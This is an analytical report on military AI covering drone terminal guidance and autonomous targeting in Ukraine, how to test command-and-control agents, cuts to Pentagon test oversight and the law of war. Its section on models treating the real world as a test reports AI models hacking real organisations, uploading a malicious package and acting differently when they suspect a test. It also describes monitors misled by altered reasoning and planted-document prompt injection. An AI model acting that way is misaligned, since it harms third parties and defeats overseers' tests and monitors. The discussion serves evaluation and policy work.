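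### How terminal guidance works

Most small attack drones in Ukraine began as remote-controlled weapons. A pilot watches video from the drone and steers it into the target, but this fails if jamming breaks the radio link in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, software takes over the steering for that last stretch. The pilot finds the target and marks it on the screen. The software stores the appearance of that patch of the image, finds it again in each new frame and steers towards it, with or without a radio link. It doesn't have to distinguish a tank from a tractor, because the pilot has already chosen the target.

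Ukrainian companies sell this software in modules that fit many kinds of drone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) estimates that it raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so a unit needs one or two drones on average to hit a target instead of five to ten. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, so better pilots or easier targets may account for part of the gain. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026), the president of Shield AI, an American company, says that weapons using its software hit at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts. This is a vendor's figure, but it is in line with CSIS's estimate.

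The early versions had obvious faults. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Both armies turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so jamming does not affect them. A Ukrainian pilot who had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly.

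Since then the technology has spread quickly. According to Axe (2026) in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, it came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes far behind the front, in 2026. He considers the jamming problem largely solved.

A pilot who uses terminal guidance delegates very little to the drone. The Hornet, a middle-strike drone, locks on at 300 to 500 metres and can dive at 200 kilometres an hour (Shumlianskyi, 2026, *American Hornet*). At that speed, it covers the remaining distance in five to nine seconds. If the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack when a bus pulls up beside the target, but a gunner has even less chance of stopping an artillery shell after firing it.

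### Drones that search for targets

A drone that searches for its own targets has a much harder task. It has to recognise kinds of objects, determine which count as targets and attack one, and a mistake at any step can kill the wrong people. The Hornet provides the best evidence from 2026, because Ukraine uses it in very large numbers and its software can do all of this.

The American company Perennial Autonomy, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet drone. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov described how his corps uses it. Commanders divide a road among units, and intelligence staff say which types of vehicle matter most. Each unit then sends drones along its section in "hunting mode". The software helps with navigation, identifies vehicles and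 steers the final approach. Shumlianskyi, who relies partly on Russian studies of wreckage, writes that the operator sees labels for the detected objects and chooses which one to attack.

The Azov officer said that the drone can also find and attack a target without an operator, but that his corps leaves the decision to a person because "we do not want to over rely on the artificial intelligence". But a source close to Perennial Autonomy told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous selection or attack, and that it deliberately built its smaller Bumblebee drone without them. The officer may have meant the modified Hornets that Ukrainian units build themselves, or another drone in the same campaign. If he is right about the Hornet, though, a person stays in the loop only because of a unit's policy, which a commander can quickly change.

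Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September 2026, or about 110 a day, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). A defence source told Rozouvan that most of the strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". The figure is the best available on scale, but "AI guidance and targeting" could mean anything from holding a lock on a truck that a person chose to choosing the truck. Journalists tried to find out which, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana), but the company behind the Hornet declined to comment on the piloting system and the Ukrainian army did not answer.

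Shumlianskyi reports that some Hornets missed because the automatic dive did not allow for small obstacles or could not turn sharply enough, while others changed targets and attacked infantry. He suggests that soldiers may have been on the drones' list of priority targets, but an operator could also have redirected them, or the software could have lost the vehicle and detected the soldiers instead. In the last case, a person would have approved an attack on a truck, but the drone would have attacked soldiers.

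There is very little public information on civilian harm from these drones. Forces News reports, based on videos, that Hornets patrol the highway between Russia and Crimea, sometimes in such numbers that they pass one another in the air. Feshchuk (2026), *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, published by Russian state media, reports an allegation that Hornets use AI to target buses full of civilians. The Russian drone designer quoted in support says only that such a system could hit a bus, and he gives no example. His concern is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that such an attack has happened.

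Russia has also used drones that guide themselves, including in an attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. That capability doesn't establish that any drone chose its own target that day.

### Full autonomy and interceptor drones

The only public claim that drones without any human link have killed soldiers in Ukraine concerns a single test. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, said that ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in 2024, switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever they found in a set area. Pilots later sent other drones to check and saw that "a couple of soldiers, and one truck" had been hit, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous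 Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the test as unconfirmed. Even if the account is accurate, it can't be used to calculate a reliable success rate, because nobody has said how many targets were in the area or what each drone did.

Kokhanovskyy heads the drone maker Aero Center, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The company's director, Ihor Matviyuk, has said that it always leaves the final decision to an operator "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". The two statements are compatible if the test was a one-off, but they show how far a company's experiments can go beyond its normal practice. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation, but that the country has no official framework for autonomous weapons. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) that the aim was efficiency,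 not "100% autonomy".

Delegation has gone further against Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. A new interceptor drone automates 95 per cent of the interception and has passed combat tests near Kharkiv, according to Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*. The figure comes from the minister Mykhailo Fedorov and measures the share of the work that the software does. Success rates are a separate measure, which UNITED24 Media gives as "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptors. The ministry's rules still require a person to verify the target in the final stages, so the remaining 5 per cent of the work may include the most important decision.

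### Image recognition in the field

Hit rates make autonomous weapons look more effective than they are because they cover only targets that have already been found. Matviyuk was much less positive about finding targets, saying in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that "automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, with no published test behind it, but he had little commercial reason to understate what such software can do. Suppose a drone unit's software finds 45 of 100 vehicles and its drones hit 75 per cent of those. The unit destroys about 34 vehicles, but the 75 per cent hit rate leaves out the 55 vehicles the software didn't find.

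The Pentagon's 2024 accuracy figures for Maven are out of date. More recent figures from Ukraine can't replace them because they measure hits and interceptions or, in Matviyuk's case, how many hidden targets software finds. An older American test is still useful as a warning about overconfidence. In 2021 an experimental Air Force program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence, according to Air Force Times. An operator who attacked whenever it reported that confidence would have been wrong most of the time. The general who described the program attributed the error to training on the wrong data.

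Opponents can also deliberately make training data out of date. In June 2026 Russian crews began painting trucks in bold white stripes, based on the "dazzle" patterns of First World War ships. According to TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, the stripes are supposed to confuse a camera and its software, as the ship patterns confused a person at a periscope. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes trucks unlike the pictures the software learned from. He expected each pattern to work only until developers had retrained the software on thousands of new images. A Ukrainian officer told UNITED24 Media that the stripes would not save the trucks "in any way".

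Both men may be right. An operator who sees a striped lorry on a military supply road will recognise it at once and can mark it for terminal guidance by hand. The paint interferes most with target recognition when a drone has lost its link and has to choose a target itself. During the weeks that retraining takes, full autonomy may therefore work worst when a unit needs it.

### Swarms, uncrewed jets and ground robots

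Software that coordinates the drones in a swarm lets one person use several at once, which reduces the number of pilots needed. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Ukrainian units have flown small swarms with a program from the American company Swarmer, one unit more than 100 times. A person picks the target, and the drones work out among themselves which attacks first and when. Choosing the wrong target can do more harm with a swarm than with a single drone, because several drones can bomb it.

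Trials of uncrewed combat jets have divided the work in much the same way. In 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI software fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board and no shots fired. In December 2025 an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built by Boeing in Australia, shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile. The aircraft manoeuvred into position by itself, but a crewed fighter shared targeting data with it and a person aboard a radar aircraft authorised the shot. Software has mastered flying more convincingly than any other part of air combat. Shooting down a lone target drone over a test range shows little about how well the aircraft would tell friend from enemy in crowded airspace, where Patriot failed.

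Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose its own target and bombed it in a NATO-backed test. The drone relied on a map that people had drawn, so they had probably done part of the selection in advance, much as an Aegis crew does by setting rules.

Reports about ground robots often suggest more autonomy than they describe. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announces the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground vehicle, but the brigade tested navigation software. President Zelensky has said that land drones supported more than 20,000 missions in three months, including a successful attack without any soldiers present. Remote operators could have made every decision in that attack. Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports Fedorov's figure that drones carry out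 over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. This figure does not measure autonomy either, because it includes every drone that a pilot steers by hand.

### Whether the conditions carry over to land war

Armed forces have delegated most to software where targets are distinctive, time is short or the enemy jams the link between weapon and operator. Only distinctive targets are a reason to expect the software to choose well. Almost nothing else has the speed and path of a ballistic missile, and few harmless aircraft could be mistaken for a Shahed drone over Kharkiv because Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights. Short warning and jamming explain why commanders want autonomy, but neither makes a vehicle easier to identify. Jamming also prevents a person from correcting the software's mistakes.

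On land, the result depends heavily on how much civilian traffic there is. The table shows what happens when 10,000 vehicles pass if software finds 45 per cent of military vehicles, a little under Matviyuk's upper limit, and wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian ones. Both rates are assumptions, and the second is probably generous to the software.

| Military share of traffic | Military vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Share of marked vehicles that are civilian |
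|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,250 | 50 | 2% |
| 1 in 5 | 900 | 80 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 45 | 99 | 69% |

The software is identical in all three rows. It might make fewer mistakes than a tired pilot on a closed supply road near the front, but on an ordinary highway most of the vehicles it attacked would be civilian. The same effect made two of Patriot's 11 engagements fatal to friendly crews, and a unit could run into it just by moving its drones from one road to another.

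Camouflage makes the problem worse. As an army conceals more of its vehicles, those that remain easy to see are increasingly civilian ones, such as buses, ambulances and delivery vans. If the army also carries supplies in civilian vans, as Russian forces seem to do, its vans look the same as everyone else's. Developers can retrain the software to attack vans, but it will then attack more of the wrong ones. Whether a person on foot is a legitimate target may depend on what he is doing or whether he is trying to surrender, and the drone's software has to classify him from a few seconds of video.

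Some parts of land war do meet the conditions for autonomous targeting. Matviyuk thinks it works in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged", and a column of tanks crossing open country is among the most distinctive ground targets. Fixed military sites are harder to identify than they seem, as the school in Minab showed, because a building may look the same after its use changes.

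The strongest objection to keeping a person in the decision is that jamming would make many of these drones useless. Terminal guidance answers much of this objection, because a person can choose the target before the link fails and the drone can then steer itself to it. The objection is stronger deep behind the front, where a drone may lose contact long before it reaches a target. Even there, a unit can restrict the drone to a stretch of road, certain hours and a few types of vehicle. It could test these restrictions by flying the drone over that road for a week without a warhead and counting how many buses it marks as targets.

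## Whether testing can show that a military AI agent is ready

Testers can learn a lot by counting the buses that a drone marks along one road, because the drone does one job and they can recognise each mistake. An AI agent that helps run a headquarters is much harder to test. It may search dozens of databases, pass work to other agents, remember last week's reports and revise a plan without being asked. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing of such agents in its Agent Network project, but existing test methods may not make that possible.

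### What it takes to call a system ready

A system can only be ready for a stated job in stated conditions. Software that misses one hostile aircraft in fifty might be acceptable as a backup for radar operators but unacceptable as their replacement. Testing produces data about what the system does, and evaluation judges the data against a standard. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates both from the decision to field the system. That decision also depends on military need, cost and schedule, and somebody outside the test organisation usually makes it. A commander may reasonably field a weak system in an emergency, even though the evidence that it is ready is no stronger than before.

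An assurance case consists of a claim that a system is acceptable, evidence for the claim, and an argument connecting the two. Suppose an air-defence command wants an agent to screen radar contacts at a port. The claim might be that the agent discards fewer than one hostile contact in 1,000, and the evidence that it discarded none of the 5,000 hostile contacts in a set of recordings. The case also needs an argument that those recordings resemble what the agent will face next winter, after the enemy has changed its drones and the agent has accumulated months of memory. If they don't, even accurate test results may reveal little about how the agent will perform at the port.

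Richard and colleagues contend that agents weaken the argument more than the claim or the evidence. They collected 240 documented testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO sources, and asked what each one assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions in four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system can be specified | Its behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample | It combines actions in more ways than anyone can list |
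| | Testers know its inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources as it works |
| | It connects to a fixed set of systems | It can gain tools and further agents after the test |
| It stays stable | Repeated trials are comparable | A small early difference can change every later step |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes even when the software version does not |
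| | Its objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities, and a misreading of orders can look like a sensible adjustment |
| It can be judged from its parts | Parts behave together much as they did in separate tests | Agents send one another free text, and outputs that are sound separately may conflict |
| It can be supervised | A person understands it and has time to intervene | It works fast, changes over time and may produce more than a person can review |

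The study is desk research supplemented by about a dozen interviews. The weaknesses it describes were inferred from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents. Secret programmes may have better methods, and public documents leave out much of what experienced testers do informally. The study gives good reason to question the usual inference from test results to performance in war, but it doesn't show that any fielded agent is unsafe.

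### How the assumptions fail in a headquarters

In one of the study's scenarios, an agent recommends how to reassign units across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attacking force exposed. Testers can't try every case, so they group cases that should produce similar behaviour and try one from each group. If they grouped both proposals as unit reassignments and tried only the first, they would see nothing wrong. They could create a separate group for units involved in the main attack, but they would have to anticipate that distinction and every other one that might matter.

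Another agent maintains a shared map of ships, aircraft and submarines for a naval task group. It decides which sensors to query, so how complete the map is depends partly on the agent being tested. It also carries its own inferences from one watch to the next without separating them from observations. An officer who takes over at 4 a.m. may see two submarines on the screen, one that a sonar has detected and one that the agent has inferred from yesterday's reports. The software has not changed, so the usual rules do not require a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the old test results valid but would defeat the purpose of a map that carries over between watches.

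In a planning scenario, three agents work separately on supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, and a fourth combines their results. Each result may be sound on its own even if the three assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. All three agents would then pass separate tests. Officers on an ordinary staff might notice the conflict because they have to talk to one another to coordinate the plan, but here the fourth agent does the coordinating.

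### How errors accumulate in long tasks

An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right, with independent errors, finishes 50 steps without an error about 61 per cent of the time, and 200 steps about 13 per cent of the time. To finish 50 steps without an error 99 per cent of the time, it could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

Real agents' errors often depend on one another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how a small early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database search, stays in an agent's working material. The agent treats it as correct in later steps, and the final product can be consistent but wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a manual review of failed runs on three common tests of agents. In roughly 20, 48 and 33 per cent of the failures, the agent appeared to have repeated or built on its own earlier errors. The reviewers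 caution that judging single steps on these tasks is subjective.

This dependence can make the 61 per cent figure too low as well as too high. Suppose an agent makes no errors in nine runs out of ten, but misreads the situation in the tenth and gets 10 per cent of its steps wrong. It still gets 99 per cent of steps right overall. About 90 per cent of its 50-step runs are now flawless, but the misread ones contain five errors on average. A staff could probably correct a plan with one error, but may not be able to save one that rests on a misunderstanding. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly finds that runs tend to go well or fail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. Average accuracy per step is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will do on a whole plan.

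### What 300 clean trials prove

Testers could instead count failures over whole tasks. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without failing. A system that fails once in 100 uses would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is roughly 0.05. At 95 per cent confidence, then, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the war with Iran, and a 1 per cent failure rate over that many uses would mean about 130 failures. The agent's true rate could be far lower, but to rule out rates above one in 13,000, testers would need about 39,000 trials without a failure, because for large numbers of such trials the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

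That calculation also requires independent trials. If the 300 trials consist of ten scenarios run 30 times each, and an agent that handles a scenario once will always handle it, the testers have only ten independent results. If the agent passes all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Agents do vary between runs, so the correct upper limit is between 1 and 26 per cent. Adding new scenarios usually lowers it more than repeating old ones.

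Memory makes the choice harder. If testers erase an agent's memory before each trial, the results are independent but apply to an agent with no accumulated notes, while the headquarters will be using one with six weeks of them. If testers leave the memory in place, each trial can affect later ones, so the 300 trials show only one possible history, and a second agent with different early experiences might do much worse.

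The calculation also assumes that war will present the same mix of situations as the test, which an intelligent opponent will try to prevent. If a flaw appears in one situation out of 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 trials will miss it, but an enemy who finds it can recreate that situation every day. Russian crews were trying to create such situations when they painted their trucks to confuse drones. The enemy could also plant text in a document that an agent is likely to retrieve, and the agent may treat that text as an instruction. Combining models gives the enemy more ways to attack. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained harmful output 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, although each complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. Testers should look for such flaws by playing the enemy, but the number they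 find depends on their skill and doesn't give a failure rate.

### When models treat the real world as a test

Incident reports from 2026 show how poorly a test can predict an AI agent's behaviour. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic initially attributed the break-ins to the models mistaking real systems for part of the exercise.

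By September Anthropic considered that explanation too simple. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers reran it from points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. It usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns, a note from the operator prohibiting access stopped its attacks completely. A mistaken belief explains part of this behaviour, but the models also interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue the task.

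Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the testing software tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also written that some part of the situation was fake, which this time was correct. Still, the results show that tests can miss a failure that is common under a combination of conditions none of them includes.

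Armed forces face the same difficulty because they have to test agents mainly in simulations and exercises. The Maven software has run in both exercises and war, so an agent inside it might see nearly the same screens in each. If the agent acts more recklessly when it concludes that it is in an exercise, it will do worse in tests than in war, unless it also mistakes the war for an exercise. An agent that behaves better when it detects a test would be more dangerous, because testers would approve it and it would then behave worse in war.

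### Narrower claims and what they cost

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support once the methods mature. None of the ten covers supervision, because evidence about supervision has to come from experiments on the people who oversee a system. Those people can only learn how far to trust the system if its behaviour is reasonably stable.

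The first step is to limit the mission. A force might approve an agent only to propose movements of supply units within one division, using four named databases, rather than for planning in general. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds for which they have designed a car. War is harder to describe in advance, and an enemy may deliberately push events outside the description. The agent then has to stop and return the work to people, quite possibly when they are busiest and most out of practice.

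A force can also enforce some rules in separate software that checks each action before the agent carries it out. For example, the software could block any order that moves the unit screening the main attack unless a named officer has approved it. This would have prevented the failure in the scenario regardless of how the agent reasoned, so it is probably the most useful of the proposals. But it works only if programmers can state the rule precisely and the data is accurate. A rule against attacking schools would not have protected the school in Minab, because the target database listed the building as a military facility.

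Testers can also measure how much an agent's results vary by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. Two headquarters that give an agent the same problem may receive different plans, and commanders should know how different the plans can be. But testing 20 scenarios with five versions of the agent's memory, 30 times each, would take 3,000 runs. If each run takes 20 minutes to review, the review would take 1,000 hours, or about a month's work for six people. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release, and the review would take up nearly all of that time.

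AI models could do much of the reviewing, but they need testing too. Richard and colleagues report that AI reviewers may change their verdicts when testers reword the marking instructions without changing the meaning. Altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions can also mislead these reviewers. Anthropic found this problem in one of its monitors, which flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when it could not.

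Finally, the evidence that an agent is ready should expire. Approval might lapse after 90 days, or whenever the agent gains a new tool. Testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it some of the inputs the live agent receives and compare their answers. If the answers differ too much, a named official would have to order new tests or withdraw the agent. Nobody yet knows how much difference is too much, and Richard and colleagues list this among the main unresolved problems. Withdrawal would deprive a headquarters of an agent it had come to depend on, possibly in the middle of a campaign. Commanders would press for exceptions, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that are not set by statute.

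All of these measures give up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. The loss is small for scheduling supplies or rerouting aircraft, because these tasks already have clear limits and people can check the results. But an agent that revises a whole campaign plan as events unfold would lose most of its purpose.

### The Pentagon's testing office after the 2025 cuts

The United States has cut back the office that oversees this extra testing. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The office's staff judge whether the armed services' tests are realistic and report the results to the secretary of war and to Congress, but they don't run most tests themselves.

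In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year and said the office had redundant functions, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows that the number of posts had risen back to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 within a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. The office still went from about two programmes per post to nearly four, and its staff told GAO that they were overseeing types of weapons they had no expertise in.

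The cuts left the unit that assesses cyber security with nine posts, only one fewer than before, and some of its skills are useful for testing agents. But the office lost its directorate for emerging technologies. The office also oversees only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and its staff worry that the services could use that route to avoid tests required by law. Software agents suit fast-track buying, so this gap in oversight may matter more for them than for ships or tanks.

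The office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. In an August letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress demanded the reports' return. They added that the department had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations GAO made in December 2025 for modernising its testing policies, although it had fully accepted seven.

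Hegseth defended the faster approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers can die waiting for a weapon as well as from using a bad one. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts, but that is weak reassurance when fewer people are looking for faults. A new system reduces the danger to soldiers only if it works, and with fewer testers the department is less likely to find out whether it does before soldiers use it.

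### People and older weapons are not fully proven either

No armed force has ever had complete proof that its weapons or officers were ready. Testing can reveal faults but can't show that none remain, and this was a problem long before AI agents, as with the M16 and the Sergeant York. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) quotes a GAO director as saying that problems with weapons testing had persisted through numerous administrations over 35 years. Officers are tested even less than weapons. An army promotes a captain to major after some courses, exercises and favourable reports, without requiring 39,000 trials free of failure. Her memory and priorities also change while she serves. If incomplete proof were reason enough to reject an AI agent, most officers would be rejected too.

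This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but the evidence for agents is still weaker than the evidence for people. Armies have centuries of experience of how officers fail, and have built staffs, ranks and inspections around those failures. Officers also tend to fail separately. If 100 majors each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading an order, about one will do so, and a neighbouring unit may notice. If 100 headquarters use copies of an agent with the same average error rate, all of them may misread the order in the same way on the same day. An army can recover from one confused headquarters far more easily than from 100.

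Comparing agents with people makes the burden of proof more reasonable. If a staff gets a type of task wrong 5 per cent of the time, about 60 independent trials without an error are enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that an agent fails less often in the same conditions. The force would first have to measure its own staff's error rate on those tasks. The Air Force's DASH trials compared software with people, but on problems outside the crews' normal training. A fairer trial would use experienced staffs working in their own fields. It would also record how serious each error was, since an agent that fails half as often is no improvement if each failure kills ten times as many people.

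## What human control requires in law, policy and argument

Even if an AI agent made fewer mistakes than an experienced staff, the people who used it would still have to obey the law of war. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out that law's rules on attacks most fully of any treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but the United States accepts the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding on all armed forces.

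### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A bridge may qualify while enemy columns are crossing it and stop qualifying once the front has moved on. Attackers must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and when in doubt they must treat a person as a civilian. Software therefore cannot establish that an attack is lawful just by identifying an object as a bridge or a person as a soldier.

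Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can help estimate the harm. It might predict, for example, that bombing a bridge would kill eight civilians at noon and one at 3 a.m. But the bridge's military value depends on what the commander plans to do next, and there is no agreed rate for converting that value into lives. Courts ask what a reasonable, well-informed person in the attacker's position would have concluded at the time. A fixed limit on civilian deaths, such as the 15 or 20 per junior militant that Israeli officers described, takes no account of the military advantage of each attack, and killing a particular militant on a given night may bring almost no advantage.

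Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. AI can therefore make the standard more demanding. If analysts need months to check thousands of old target entries against new satellite images, a commander can argue that the check was not feasible before a war. That argument is much weaker if software can do the check overnight.

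The Protocol gives these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That includes the person who approves a strike, and probably also the officer who sets an interceptor drone's target profile or the score above which a person rated by Lavender becomes a target. It does not include software. The treaty doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each shot. Governments broadly agree that people must make these judgments, but disagree about how long before an attack people may make them and how many attacks a single judgment may cover.

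### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. According to a Congressional Research Service primer, human judgment here means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander who sends interceptors over a stretch of sea until four o'clock could meet this standard without seeing any of the targets.

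The directive allows autonomous weapons, including those that attack people, but requires realistic testing and a legal review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this approval, including supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the approval requirement for urgent military need.

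The directive mainly governs weapons, so it places few limits on software such as Maven that recommends targets for a person to approve. Its categories are also hard to apply to weapons with several modes. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Read literally, this definition covers the Hornet drone if the Azov officer was right about what it can do, even though his corps always has a person choose the target. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

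### Treaty talks, Congress and nuclear weapons

Most governments at the latest UN talks wanted a binding treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

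*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain. Overnight it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone. Under the final text, states were only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

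A group of government experts will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

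Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. They have a point, because distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, and a badly written definition could restrict Patriot batteries while missing the software that compiles target lists. But existing law does not settle how far ahead of an attack people may make the necessary judgments, so repeating that the law applies would not help much. Løvold expects governments that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention. Governments negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions that way, but neither the United States nor Russia joined them.

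In the United States, campaigners have focused on the annual defence bill. On 22 October 2026, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include "robust guardrails" on safety, ethics and legal obligations in the fiscal year 2027 bill. A rule in the bill would be harder to remove than a Pentagon directive, because the Pentagon could not rewrite it alone.

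Governments have made more specific promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. These are political statements that later governments can abandon. The 2024 agreement is narrower than the 2022 statement because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A leader could comply with it while relying entirely on software to interpret satellite data and summarize the results.

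A false alarm in 1983 showed how much a human decision-maker's information matters. A Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more. He could doubt the system because he knew something about nuclear war that did not come from it.

### The conditions of control

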